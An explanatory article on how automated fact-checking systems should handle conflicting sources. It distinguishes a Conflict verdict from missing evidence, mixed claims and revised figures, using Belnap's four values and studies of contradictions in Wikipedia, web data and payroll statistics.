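# Handling conflicting sources in automated verification: when to answer Conflict instead of Right or Wrong

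## What each verdict asserts

In automated claim verification, or automated fact-checking, software checks statements against documents. The verifier, usually a language model with a search tool, takes one claim, finds relevant documents and returns a verdict. Right and Wrong, which most datasets call "supported" and "refuted", decide the claim. Not enough evidence means that the documents found do not settle the claim either way. Some verifiers also have Conflict, for claims on which credible sources contradict each other and nothing available resolves the contradiction. A source is credible in this sense if its statement on this kind of matter would normally be enough to decide a claim.

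Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built *FEVER*, a dataset of 185,445 claims, by altering sentences from Wikipedia and having annotators check the results against the encyclopedia. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. The verdict Supported requires two articles, one that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that describes that county as the most populous in the country. The annotators had to judge whether the selected sentences alone gave them "strong reason to believe the claim is true".

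An almanac as reliable as Wikipedia on county populations might rank a county in Illinois first. Right would still be a statement about the world: it is correct if the riots happened in Los Angeles County and more people live there than in any other county. Conflict is a statement about the two sources. It is correct if they contradict each other and no available evidence decides between them, whatever the true populations are. Conflict can therefore be the correct verdict on a true claim or a false one. It can also stop being correct when the census office publishes a count, even if the populations haven't changed. Not enough evidence is also a statement about documents, which is one reason people confuse it with Conflict.

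### Four values for a computer with several informants

The logician Nuel Belnap worked out the difference in *How a computer should think* (1977), which describes a question-answering computer that receives information from several informants, any of whom may be mistaken. For each statement, the computer records whether anyone has asserted it and whether anyone has denied it, which gives four possible states.

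- Told true: at least one informant has asserted the statement and none has denied it.
- Told false: at least one informant has denied it and none has asserted it.
- Told both: one informant has asserted it and another has denied it.
- Told neither: no informant has said anything about it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* presents the four values as the subsets of a set with two members, true and false. "Told neither" is the empty set, which logicians call a gap, and "told both" is the full set, which they call a glut. Belnap called the four "told values", a term that *Remarks on Semantic Information and Logic* uses for information about truth and falsity rather than truth and falsity themselves.

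The verdict Not enough evidence corresponds to the gap, and Conflict to the glut. Both leave the user without a yes or no, but they call for different next steps. After a gap, it makes sense to search further. After a glut, the search has already found evidence on both sides, and more documents of the same kind will mostly add weight to one side or the other. The user then needs a reason to prefer one source or, failing that, a plain account of which sources support each answer.

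Belnap worried that, because a single contradiction entails every statement in classical logic, one bad entry in the database would let the computer derive nonsense about unrelated matters. A language model does not derive its verdicts that way, so the danger hardly applies to it, but Belnap's way of recording conflicting information still does.

A document can seem to deny a claim without doing so. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian", set against a Wikipedia sentence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer. They advised annotators to answer NotEnoughInfo, since a person may hold two citizenships and the sentence does not rule out a Canadian one. If another page described Shakira as a Canadian citizen, the two pages would not contradict each other. A verifier that treats "Colombian" as "not Canadian" incorrectly answers Wrong when given the first page alone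 and Conflict when given both.

Belnap's scheme also does not weight sources. One denial from an unreliable source moves a statement from "told true" to "told both", and no later document can move it back, because the computer only adds to its records. With enough searching on the open web, many settled claims would end up as "told both". Conflict therefore requires "told both", but also credible sources on each side and a disagreement that remains after an attempt to resolve it.

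The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices* describes another limit of the four values, which suffice only while each informant reports plain truth or plain falsity. If one informant reports "true only" and another reports "both true and false", the computer cannot record this as "told both" without losing information, and a complete record needs sixteen values. Real documents often report "both true and false", as when a review article finds that the studies on a question are split. A verifier doesn't need sixteen verdicts, but it should treat such a review as direct evidence that the answer is Conflict, not as one more vote for or against.

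### Mixed claims, misleading claims and an unsure verifier

The label "conflict" is often misapplied, most commonly to compound claims with one true part and one false part. *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking social media posts, clearly distinguishes evidence-level conflict, where documents take opposing stances on the same fact, from aggregation-level conflict, where the parts of one claim receive verdicts that support different verdicts on the whole.

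Their example is a post asserting that a newly published study links COVID-19 vaccines to a rise in excess deaths. If the post is split into separate claims, the evidence may support one, that excess mortality rose, and refute the other, that vaccination caused the rise. This can happen even when no documents contradict each other. The same post can also involve evidence-level conflict, because a widely shared headline presents the study as vindicating opponents of vaccination, while the journal that published it and several epidemiologists explain that it shows no such causal relationship. Only this second kind of disagreement can lead to Conflict, and here it probably should not, since a journal's statement about what its own study shows outweighs a headline about it.

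Belnap's rules count "A and B" as told false as soon as either part is told false. A true part joined to a false part therefore gets the verdict Wrong, which seems correct. The rules work less well when informants disagree about A and nobody has mentioned B. The conjunction then counts as told false, because someone denied A, and not as told true. A fact-checker who answered Wrong on that basis would be taking one side of an open dispute.

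*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) handles that combination better. Its verifier checks sentences in the long research reports that search-equipped language models write. A sentence is Contradictory if a reliable source refutes any part of it and no equally strong source supports that part. Otherwise, it is Inconclusive if any part remains unresolved, and Supported if none does. A sentence with the disputed A and the unmentioned B is therefore Inconclusive. But a single label doesn't show which part of the sentence led to it. Where the parts can stand alone, separate verdicts are more useful to a reader, such as Right for the claim that deaths rose and Wrong for the claim that vaccines caused the rise.

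A claim can be true and still mislead. Suppose an advertisement states that a drug halves the risk of an illness, but omits that the risk falls from two in ten thousand to one in ten thousand. Every source may agree on both numbers, so the verdict should be Right, with the missing context attached. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, puts such claims in the same class as real disagreement between sources, under the name "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". This makes sense for fact-checkers, because in both cases the public needs an explanation more than a label. But the combined class is awkward for a verifier that must report whether the sources disagree.

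The verifier's own uncertainty is the hardest of these to keep out of a Conflict verdict, because it is always present and Conflict can seem a legitimate way to report it. A single badly scanned table can leave a verifier evenly split between Right and Wrong even though no sources disagree. Conversely, two official bodies may publish incompatible figures for the same quantity, and the verifier can be almost certain that Conflict is the correct answer. The verifier should express its uncertainty in the probability that accompanies the verdict.

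Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) revive Belnap's computer in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, and their version shows how easily the two are confused. They use a language model as the informant, asking it in one prompt whether it can verify a statement and in another whether it can refute it, then pair the answers. The model could do neither for the statement that America was discovered in 1492, because the date fits the history of European exploration but leaves out the indigenous peoples and the Norse. The four combinations look the same as Belnap's, but there is only one informant and no document, so "both" means that the model's two answers contradict each other.

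When the system abstained on its inconsistent and uncertain cases, it answered fewer questions, but its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight, rose by roughly six percentage points on two sets of factual questions. In a test on a medication-safety knowledge base, the method flagged 92 contradictions that corresponded to medically significant errors, including an inference that opioids are not addictive. A flag like that points to a mistake someone should correct, so it would be odd to report it as a dispute among pharmacologists.

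### Five sets of verdicts

Most verification work uses three verdicts, so designers must merge some of Belnap's four states, and they disagree about which. Two more systems help show the range of choices. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) checks whether a language model's output is faithful to its source documents. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) grades the answers of web-searching models against the pages they cite. The table gives each scheme's verdict on a claim in each state, and the last column covers only contradictions that nothing resolves.

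| Scheme | Told true | Told false | Told neither | Told both, unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, Thorne and colleagues | Supported | Refuted | NotEnoughInfo | no verdict of its own |
| AVeriTeC, Schlichtkrull and colleagues | supported | refuted | not enough evidence | conflicting evidence/cherry-picking |
| VeriTrail, Metropolitansky and Larson | Fully Supported | Not Fully Supported | Not Fully Supported | Inconclusive |
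| DeepFact, Huang and colleagues | Supported | Contradictory | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| LongSearchEval, Liu and colleagues | correct | incorrect | incorrect | no verdict of its own |

"Inconclusive" has different meanings in the two rows where it appears. In VeriTrail, it means that the source text is ambiguous or conflicting and neither of the other verdicts is clearly favoured. A claim that the source never mentions is labelled Not Fully Supported instead. In DeepFact, "Inconclusive" covers both missing evidence and conflicting evidence without a clear resolution, so a user can't tell from the label whether to keep searching or to examine two papers that disagree.

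LongSearchEval has a third verdict, "unverifiable", but Liu and colleagues reserve it for answers whose cited pages all fail to open, for example because of a timeout or a site that blocks automated visitors. If the pages open and contradict one another, the grader still has to choose between correct and incorrect. Zhang and colleagues pay attention to conflict in CoVer, but it also adds up the evidence on each side, weighted by quality, and returns either Supported or Refuted. They treat an exact tie as Refuted.

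### Abstention or finding

Researchers also disagree, mostly without saying so, about what a Conflict verdict is. Some treat it as an abstention, meaning that the verifier does not say whether the claim is true. An abstention cannot be incorrect and only lowers coverage, the share of claims that get an answer. Others treat Conflict as a class like Right and Wrong, a finding about the sources that can be correct or incorrect.

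A team's scoring method shows which reading it has adopted. Metropolitansky and Larson treat Inconclusive as an abstention. Their main comparison excludes every claim for which any of the methods compared returned that verdict (4% of claims in one dataset and 8% in the other). They also tried counting all Inconclusive verdicts as correct, and then all as incorrect, and the results barely changed. This supports their ranking of methods, but it cannot show whether the Inconclusive verdicts were justified. In the dataset of book summaries, the human labels were all either Fully Supported or Not Fully Supported, so no label could match an Inconclusive verdict. Liu and colleagues similarly use an "Upper Score" that counts every unverifiable answer as potentially correct, which is a reasonable allowance for pages that would not load.

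Schlichtkrull and colleagues treat their fourth verdict as a class. Annotators assign it to particular claims, and a verifier that returns "supported" for one of those claims is wrong. DeepFact falls between the two readings. Its annotators can mark a sentence Inconclusive, but for scoring, Huang and colleagues follow earlier work and merge Inconclusive with Contradictory into a single "Unsupported" label. As a result, a verifier that labels a disputed finding false gets full credit.

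Whether Conflict is treated as an abstention or as a class can change which verifier ranks higher. In an invented test of 100 claims, the sources conflict on ten. Verifier A answers Conflict on twenty claims, including all ten disputed ones, and judges 76 of the other 80 correctly. Verifier B answers Conflict on only the ten disputed claims and judges 83 of the other 90 correctly. If Conflict is an abstention, A ranks higher, with 95% accuracy on the claims it answered against 92% for B. If Conflict is a class, A's ten incorrect Conflict verdicts also count as errors, so it scores 86% and B scores 93%.

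The first kind of test rewards a verifier for answering Conflict whenever a claim is difficult. Only the second kind applies the definition, under which a Conflict verdict is false if the sources do not contradict each other or if available evidence settles the matter. Treating Conflict as a class also makes the test harder to build, because someone has to establish, for each claim, that two documents that appear to disagree are making incompatible statements about the same thing.

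## How often credible sources disagree, and why

### Contradictions inside Wikipedia

Counting real contradictions requires people to check each candidate by hand. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) did this for the English Wikipedia as of 1 November 2024 in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. They split articles into statements that each contain one piece of information, and called a statement inconsistent if anything else in the encyclopedia contradicted it. To find candidates, they built CLAIRE, a search agent that runs on a language model. CLAIRE searches for passages that might contradict a statement, looks up unfamiliar terms and people with similar names, searches again based on what it has found, and scores the statement's inconsistency from 0 to 1.

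Of 700 statements drawn at random, CLAIRE flagged 44, and human checkers confirmed 23 of those, or 3.3% of the sample. The 99% confidence interval is 1.6% to 5.0%, which corresponds to between 37.6 million and 121.9 million inconsistent facts in the whole encyclopedia. Semnani and colleagues call 3.3% a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the other 656 statements. That is slightly too strong, because sampling error means the true rate could still be below 3.3%. They also report rates by subject, including 17.7% for history, the highest, and 5.6% for mathematics. These rates seem to count flagged statements as well as confirmed ones, and 23 confirmed cases are too few to divide by subject.

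The same method turned up contradictions in datasets that researchers use to test verifiers. FEVEROUS is a successor to FEVER that also draws on Wikipedia's tables. Another part of Wikipedia contradicts 7.3% of its "supported" claims, so the label depends on which article the annotators happened to use. The rate was 4.0% in AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have unique answers. One of the contradicted FEVEROUS claims concerns François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A table in another article dates the title to 1492, the year of his birth, so someone may have entered the wrong date. Nobody had yet corrected it, Bayer (2025) noted in *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, a review for the Wikipedia newsletter The Signpost.

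Conflict is the right verdict for few of these contradictions. Semnani and colleagues define an inconsistency as an error that an editor can correct by checking the original sources. A verifier restricted to Wikipedia might reasonably answer Conflict on the Châtellerault claim, but one that can open the histories behind the two articles should usually be able to settle it.

To see what the contradictions look like, Semnani and colleagues assembled WikiCollide, a set of 955 human-labeled statements, of which 331 (34.7%) are inconsistent. That share doesn't represent Wikipedia as a whole, because they started with 89,300 statements from articles that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important and kept only 1,880 for which a simple filter had found a possible contradiction. Annotators then removed statements that misrepresented their source paragraphs. Bayer makes the same point about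 the selection, but thinks the mix of contradiction types should still give an idea of which are most frequent.

| Type of inconsistency in WikiCollide | Share of 331 |
|---|---|
| Numerical, off by one unit | 23.0% |
| Numerical, larger difference | 31.7% |
| Logical, direct contradiction | 14.8% |
| Logical, contradiction by inference | 2.7% |
| Different definitions of a term | 10.6% |
| Dates, durations or order of events | 7.9% |
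| Identity of a person, place or organisation | 6.0% |
| Category | 2.1% |
| Location | 1.2% |

Numerical differences make up 54.7% of the total. The types mostly describe how two statements differ, not why. In one off-by-one case, an article places the oldest readable sentence in Egyptian in the 28th century BC. Another article dates the seal that carries it to about 2690 BC, in the 27th century, and a third gives "28th or 27th century", so the date is probably uncertain and may be a matter for scholars. In a case with a larger difference, an article described the architect Lúcio Costa as 29 years old in 1936, although he was born in February 1902 and was therefore 34. The sentence comes from the article on Oscar Niemeyer, and the writer probably meant Niemeyer's age, so the error only needs an editor's correction.

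Semnani and colleagues compared detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector that gives scores has no single error rate, because lowering the threshold catches more contradictions but also raises more false alarms. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen inconsistent statement scores higher than a randomly chosen consistent one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. CLAIRE, running on the 2024 model GPT-4o, reached 75.1% on the test half of WikiCollide, the best result of the three systems compared, so it ranked about one in four pairs the wrong way round. Its accuracy was 69.3%, while calling every statement consistent would have scored 59.0%.

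A designer can learn more from the false alarms than from the score. All the systems often confused people or things that share a name. WikiCollide includes a pair of articles that could cause this mistake. One says the gunmaker John Browning had a half-brother, Jonathan, born in 1859, while the other says Jonathan Browning was born in 1805. The second Jonathan is their father. CLAIRE also raised false alarms over rounded numbers, statements about different periods, and an album called *DoriMusu 1* in Japanese and *Dreams 1* in English. It sometimes treated two people's differing beliefs as a contradiction between facts.

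Human reviewers rejected nearly half of CLAIRE's 44 flags in the random sample. GPT-5, a later model, did better on the easier task of finding inconsistencies within a single document. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2026), it pointed out 196 possible inconsistencies in 50 research papers, and reviewers judged 136 of them genuine.

### Stock prices and flight times

Disagreement is more common on the open web. For *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) entered 1,510 unambiguous questions into Google and asked annotators to read up to ten results for each. About 25% of the questions produced more than one answer. Two pages counted as conflicting if a reader would get different answers from them, which is a looser standard than contradiction. Only one annotator handled each question. When one of the researchers repeated 50 of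 the judgements, agreement was decent but not high (Cohen's kappa of 0.615, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

An older study, *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2012), found far more disagreement in data that most people would expect to be clean. It tracked 1,000 stocks on 55 stock websites every weekday in July 2011, and 1,200 flights on 38 flight websites every day that December. It compared 16 quantities for each stock, such as the closing price and the dividend, and the gates and the scheduled and actual times for each flight. The team matched the sites' differing column names by hand and ignored differences of up to 10 minutes for times and up to 1% of a quantity's median value for numbers.

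Even so, on the day they examined most closely, 83% of the stock items had more than one value, with an average of 3.7 values per item. One website, StockSmart, had stopped updating its data five weeks earlier, and excluding it lowered the share to 63%. For flights, 39% of the items had more than one value.

Much of the gap between 3.3%, 25% and 83% may come from the number of documents compared. If each source independently has a 3% chance of giving an outlying value, the chance that at least one of *n* sources does so is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is 26% for ten sources and 78% for fifty. This is only an illustration, because real websites are not independent and their error rates vary widely. But it suggests that one page that differs from many others is weak evidence for Conflict.

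Li and colleagues then looked for causes by hand. In each domain they examined 20 randomly chosen items and the five items with the most values.

| Cause of the disagreement | Example | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different meaning | Departure from the gate, or take-off | 46% | 33% |
| Different company under one symbol | "SY" for Sybase, later for Salvepar | 6% | none |
| Out-of-date value | An arrival time for a cancelled flight | 34% | 11% |
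| Wrong unit | 76 billion in place of 76 million | one case | none |
| Plain error | A wrong scheduled time | 11% | 56% |

These percentages are based on few cases. Li and colleagues mention that four stock cases were plain errors, or 11%, which implies about 35 diagnosed cases in all. The flight percentages would fit as few as nine cases, five of them errors. With so few, the true share of plain errors could be anywhere from about a fifth to more than four fifths. The category "different meaning" also involved some judgement. Li and colleagues used it when a quantity could have several definitions and a site differed from the most common value on a large fraction of items. This rule is sensible, but a site with a persistent bug would also meet it.

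The contrast between stock and flight data is still plausible. A closing price has one meaning, and the sites gave an average of only 1.14 different values for the previous day's close. They gave an average of 6.89 for the price-to-earnings ratio, which depends on whose earnings figure is used and what period it covers. Dividends can cover a quarter, a half-year or a year, and a 52-week low may or may not include the current day. Most flight data leave less room for interpretation, so a larger share of the disagreement is error.

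The most common value was correct for 90.8% of the stock items and 86.4% of the flight items that Li and colleagues could check. For flights, they used the airlines' own websites as the reference. For stocks, they used a vote among five well-known financial sites, so the 90.8% partly measures how well the larger group of sites agreed with those five. When more than half of the sites agreed on a stock value, they were right 98% of the time. For flights the figure was 88%, and when only 50% to 60% of the sites gave the leading flight value, it was right half the time.

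Copying explains much of that weakness. Li and colleagues found five groups of flight sites that shared their data, for example by embedding another site's search form. The two largest groups, nine sites in total, had average accuracies of only 0.71 and 0.53. When Li and colleagues kept only one site from each group, the share of flight items on which the most common value was correct rose from 0.864 to 0.927. For stocks, the same step raised it only from 0.908 to 0.923, because the largest group, 11 sites supplied by one data company, was mostly accurate. Sites that copy from each other share an evidence root, the original document or measurement behind them, and a verifier that counts them separately can treat a copied error as agreement among independent sources.

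### Five types and what to do about them

These causes call for different responses, which Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) set out in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*. They collected 458 search queries, with about nine Google results for each. Two expert annotators independently assigned every query to one of five types, then discussed their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result.

| Type | Queries | Example | Expected response |
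|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | The Titanic sailed on "10 April 1912" or in "April 1912" | Answer plainly |
| Complementary information | 115 | Whether public transport is faster than driving, which depends on the city | Combine the answers, without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Describe the debate neutrally |
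| Outdated information | 62 | 35, 37 or 38 countries that recognise same-sex marriage | Prefer the latest figure |
| Misinformation | 5 | A wrong release date for a season of *Prison Break* | Disregard the wrong source |

Cattan and colleagues chose queries from datasets known to produce disagreement, so their counts do not show how common each type is on the web. The number of misinformation cases may be small partly because Google tries to keep unreliable pages out of its top results. Knowing the type helps language models answer appropriately. When Cattan and colleagues told models the correct type, the share of responses that followed the expected behaviour rose by about 24 percentage points on average.

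Their responses are for a system that answers questions, so a verifier has to translate them into verdicts. Only conflicting opinions or research outcomes, including disagreements among historians, lead naturally to Conflict. With complementary information, the verdict depends on which city or definition the claim concerns. If nothing in the claim indicates which one and the answers differ, the verifier should report the verdict for each reading. Misinformation should lead to Right or Wrong once the verifier has a reason to reject the bad source.

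Outdated information needs more care in verification than in question answering. Someone who asks how many countries recognise same-sex marriage wants today's number, but a claim about 2022 must be checked against the number for 2022, so the newest page may be the wrong source. Human labels also go out of date. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) examined 50 apparent mistakes by their conflict detector and traced 28 to faulty labels, including answers that had since changed.

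A short extract may not show whether two answers conflict or complement each other. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", Google's snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. Cattan and colleagues found that the full articles described different events, such as the start of a company division or the release of a first car, so they gave their annotators longer passages from the pages. A verifier that read only the snippets would have reported a conflict where there was none.

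### The order of checks

Taken together, these findings suggest the order in which a verifier should examine documents that seem to disagree:

1. Do they describe the same thing, under the same definition?
2. Do their statements apply to the same date or period?
3. Are they equally precise, or could one figure be a rounded form of the other?
4. If they are still incompatible, which source is more reliable on this point?

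A contradiction that survives all four checks is a candidate for Conflict.

Each check depends on the ones before it. If one website includes today's price in its 52-week low and another leaves it out, comparing their publication dates will not explain the difference. Dates also have to match before the verifier allows for rounding. A town's population may grow by less than 1% in a year, so a verifier that allowed for rounding first could treat two correct figures for different years as the same figure, and would then be unable to judge a claim that the town had grown.

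Source quality comes last because judging it early can penalise a source for using a different definition. In the stock data, Bloomberg's accuracy was 0.83, while the other four well-known financial sites all scored above 0.9. Li and colleagues suggest that Bloomberg may have defined some quantities differently, including earnings per share and yield. A verifier that ranked sources by this score would give Bloomberg less weight even on quantities that every site defines the same way.

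Doing the checks in this order also saves work, at least where definitions vary. In the small stock sample, differences in meaning, identity and date account for 86% of the diagnosed causes, so the first two checks would have left about one case in seven for the later ones. More than half of the flight cases would have reached the fourth check, where the airline's own website could settle most of them.

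Li and colleagues removed small differences before counting, so their figures don't show how often sources differ only in precision. In *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026) compared answers from Wikipedia's tables with answers from Wikidata, a structured database run by the same foundation. In about a fifth of the comparisons, one answer was merely more precise or more complete than the other. For example, a table gives 1981 as the release year of *Chariots of Fire*, while Wikidata lists six exact dates in 1981 and 1982 for different countries. Their overall mismatch rate of 61.4% can't be used to estimate disagreement, because it includes errors in translating the questions into database queries.

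Two other examples from Wei and colleagues show how the first two checks work. A table gives 16 May 2018 for the finale of the television series *Designated Survivor*, and Wikidata gives 7 June 2019. The earlier date belongs to the second season, which viewers expected to be the last until the series was renewed, so the second check resolves the difference. Dakar's elevation, which is 22 metres in a table and 10 metres in Wikidata, is harder to resolve. They class it as a direct conflict but add that the two figures may come from different places in the city.

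A verifier should dismiss a disagreement only when something in the documents, or in the publishers' notes on method, establishes that the sources define their figures differently. A possible difference is not enough, because almost any two numbers can be reconciled by assuming an unstated difference in definition, and a verifier that accepted such assumptions would almost never answer Conflict. If the verifier finds no such evidence for Dakar, the disagreement goes on to the later checks with the question of location still open.

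Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* when they tested 11 "decision models" on 406 of Cattan and colleagues' queries. These models return probabilities for a fixed set of options and write no text. When asked to choose directly among the five types, they were right 50% to 67% of the time. Accuracy fell for all 11 models when Khatri and colleagues replaced that choice with separate yes/no questions, including whether all the answers could be correct, and combined the results in a fixed order. One model labelled 89 of the 102 queries on contested topics as complementary information because it tended to answer that opposing opinions could all be correct.

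Khatri and colleagues also tried asking first whether the topic was contested. This brought that model back to about its original accuracy, but no model did significantly better than with the direct question, and four did significantly worse. The result counts against turning the four checks into a chain of yes/no answers in which an early mistake decides the verdict. It leaves open whether to check definitions before dates, because decision models cannot look anything up between questions. A safer design would gather evidence in the order of the checks, then have the verifier choose the verdict based on all of it.

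## Checking that the documents describe the same thing at the same date

The first two checks establish whether two documents describe the same thing at the same time. This can take some work because writers leave out what they expect readers to know. For example, one row of a table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency that counts jobs, lists the change in employment for January 2026 as both +130,000 and −2,649,000. The first number is seasonally adjusted, which means that statisticians have removed the swings that recur every year, such as layoffs after the holidays, and the second is unadjusted. A news story with one number and a spreadsheet with the other would both be correct, even though they would seem to disagree by almost 2.8 million jobs.

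### Writing out the qualifiers

Before comparing documents, the verifier should rewrite the relevant statement from each one to include its qualifiers, the details that specify what the statement is about. These may be in the sentence itself, a table heading, a footnote or the publisher's notes on method. Eight kinds of qualifier cover most factual claims.

| Qualifier | Example of a difference |
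|---|---|
| Entity | Georgia the country, or Georgia the US state |
| Model or version | The 2025 or the 2026 edition of a laptop |
| Definition of the quantity | Jobs before or after seasonal adjustment |
| Conditions of measurement | Battery life while playing video, or while browsing |
| Unit | A US gallon, or a British one that is about a fifth larger |
| Place | A record for the world, or for the United States |
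| Period described | Jobs added in September, or in September and October together |
| Date of publication | A first estimate, or a revised one two months later |

Two different values contradict each other only if the first seven qualifiers match, after conversion to a common unit. Publication dates don't have to match, but they show which statement came later and so might replace the other. Database designers distinguish these two kinds of date as "valid time", when a fact holds, and "transaction time", when someone recorded it. A verifier that stores one date per document will usually store the publication date, which is the wrong one for deciding whether two statements cover the same period.

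The procedure has five steps:

1. Rewrite each document's statement on its own, and put "not stated" for any qualifier the document does not give.
2. Do the same for the claim.
3. Look for the missing qualifiers where publishers tend to put them, such as table notes, methods pages and full product specifications.
4. Set aside statements that differ from the claim in any of the first seven qualifiers. They normally neither support nor deny it.
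5. Compare the values that remain. If they differ, the disagreement goes on to the check for rounding.

If a qualifier stays unstated after a proper search, as with Dakar's elevation, the disagreement goes forward with that question open.

The verifier should rewrite each statement separately because a model that is looking for a contradiction may invent one. For *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) checked 261 tags that Wikipedia editors had used to mark contradictory passages. They confirmed 130 of them and used those to write 253 questions, each with two passages that lead to different answers. They then asked language models to look for contradictions in 48 of the cases. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 found and reasonably explained the contradiction about 88% of the time. But when the researchers edited the passages so that they agreed, GPT-4 recognised only 44% of the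 pairs as free of conflict and made up reasons for a contradiction in the rest. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the precaution takes little extra work.

In 92 of the 253 cases, the contradiction is implicit, so a reader has to infer it. For example, one passage gives the number of people who survived the sinking of the Lusitania, while the other implies a different number, 764, by giving 1,959 people aboard and 1,195 dead. Both passages describe the same sinking in 1915, so a difference in date can't explain the contradiction. A difference in definition might, for example if one count leaves out people who reached land and then died of their injuries.

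In another pair, three monks know the secret recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse according to one passage, and two monks at the Grande Chartreuse monastery know it according to the other. Hou and colleagues class this as a contradiction, as did the editor who tagged it, but I would be slower to do so...

since the number changes whenever a monk dies or learns the recipe, and a third monk could live in another monastery. A verifier should look for the date and place behind each count before it answers Conflict.

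### Variants of a laptop and a mountain

Product specifications can give different numbers that are all correct. Suppose the claim is that an invented laptop, the Merle 14, weighs 1.24 kg. A search finds four documents, each giving a different weight.

| Document | Weight | Qualifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's product page | "from 1.24 kg" | 2026 model, US version, smallest battery, rated |
| German shop | 1.31 kg | 2026 model, European version, larger battery, rated |
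| Magazine test | 1.33 kg | Same version as in the shop, measured |
| Older review | 1.38 kg | 2025 model, measured |

The older review doesn't count because it describes another model year. The maker and the shop describe different regional versions. The word "from" also makes 1.24 kg a minimum across the US configurations, so only a lighter one would contradict it. The shop's weight and the magazine's are for the same version and differ by 20 grams. A small gap is normal because a rated weight is the maker's figure for the whole production run, while the magazine weighed a single laptop. Whether 20 grams counts as agreement depends on the tolerance.

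If a maker rates a battery at 18 hours and three magazines measure 11, the claim that the maker rates it at 18 hours is still Right. To check the claim that the battery lasts 18 hours, the verifier has to compare the screen brightness and workload in each test. If the magazines followed the maker's test conditions and still got 11 hours, their results contradict the rating.

The official height of Mount Everest depends on the definition used. For years, Nepal gave the height as 8,848 metres, from an Indian survey in the 1950s, while China used 8,844.43 metres, from its own survey in 2005. The larger figure is the height of the snow on the summit, and the smaller one is the height of the rock underneath. In 2010, the two governments agreed to recognise both. In December 2020, they jointly announced a new snow height of 8,848.86 metres.

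The 2005 Chinese team also measured about 3.5 metres of snow and ice on top of the rock. Adding this to the rock height gives about 8,847.93 metres, so the choice of surface accounts for most of the 4.43-metre difference between the 2005 and 2020 figures. The remaining 0.93 metres could come from changes in the snow, better instruments, or a different estimate of where sea level would lie beneath the mountain.

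A mountain's height ordinarily includes permanent snow and ice, so "Everest is 8,848.86 metres high" is Right and "Everest is 8,844.43 metres high" is Wrong. The verdict on the second claim should mention that 8,844.43 metres is the rock height from a 2005 survey. A claim that specifies the rock height from that survey is Right. The new figure rounds to 8,849 metres, so a verifier that accepts the old figure of 8,848 needs a tolerance of almost a metre. A contradiction would pass the first check only if the sources gave incompatible heights for the same surface.

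### Changes, revisions and corrections

A publisher may replace a figure because the world has changed, because better information has come in, or because the old figure was a mistake. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the first. Until February 2024, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea shared the record for the most Album of the Year wins, with four each, so a page from 2023 that lists the tie is still accurate about 2023.

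A revision replaces an earlier estimate for the same period. The old value is then no longer the best answer for any date, but it remains true that the publisher once reported it. The same applies to a corrected error. Telling the two apart matters mainly for judging the source, because an error, unlike a routine revision, might be a sign of carelessness.

Some changes fall between a revision and the correction of a mistake. On 11 March 2026, the US Census Bureau released what it called a corrected January file for the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the unemployment rate. This looks more like a revision, because the new file reflects updated population controls, the totals that statisticians use to scale up a sample, according to the bureau's *CPS Dataset Revision Archive Footnotes* (2026). The bureau kept the original file online because the January jobs report relied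 on it. Anyone who recalculates the unemployment rate from the new file may therefore get a different number from the published one, even though neither is miscalculated.

The monthly payroll figures are the clearest example of revision. The Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026) explains how the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises them. The Bureau surveys about 121,000 businesses and government agencies and publishes its first estimate when just over 55% of the responses are in. It has about 91% by the second estimate and more than 93% by the third. Every February, it also adjusts the figures to match a much fuller count, mostly from unemployment insurance records, and recalculates the seasonal adjustment for the previous five years. A monthly figure can therefore change twice within about two months, and then again every February for several years.

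The first estimate of job growth for September 2026 was 29,000, as reported in PBS News' *Disappointing 29,000 jobs added in September as unemployment ticks up* (2026). The second was 60,000. On 4 December, the bureau lowered the September estimate to 3,000, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Payroll Data Put Combined September-October Gain at 147,000* (2026). In the same release, it lowered October's estimate from 165,000 to 144,000. The two cuts total 78,000 jobs, the figure reported in PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

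| Claim | Verdict on 5 December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The official estimate for September 2026 is 3,000 | Right | It is the latest estimate |
| The official estimate for September 2026 is 29,000 | Wrong | The bureau has replaced it twice |
| The bureau first reported 29,000 for September 2026 | Right | Later revisions can't change this |
| The bureau first reported 60,000 for September 2026 | Wrong | This was the second estimate |
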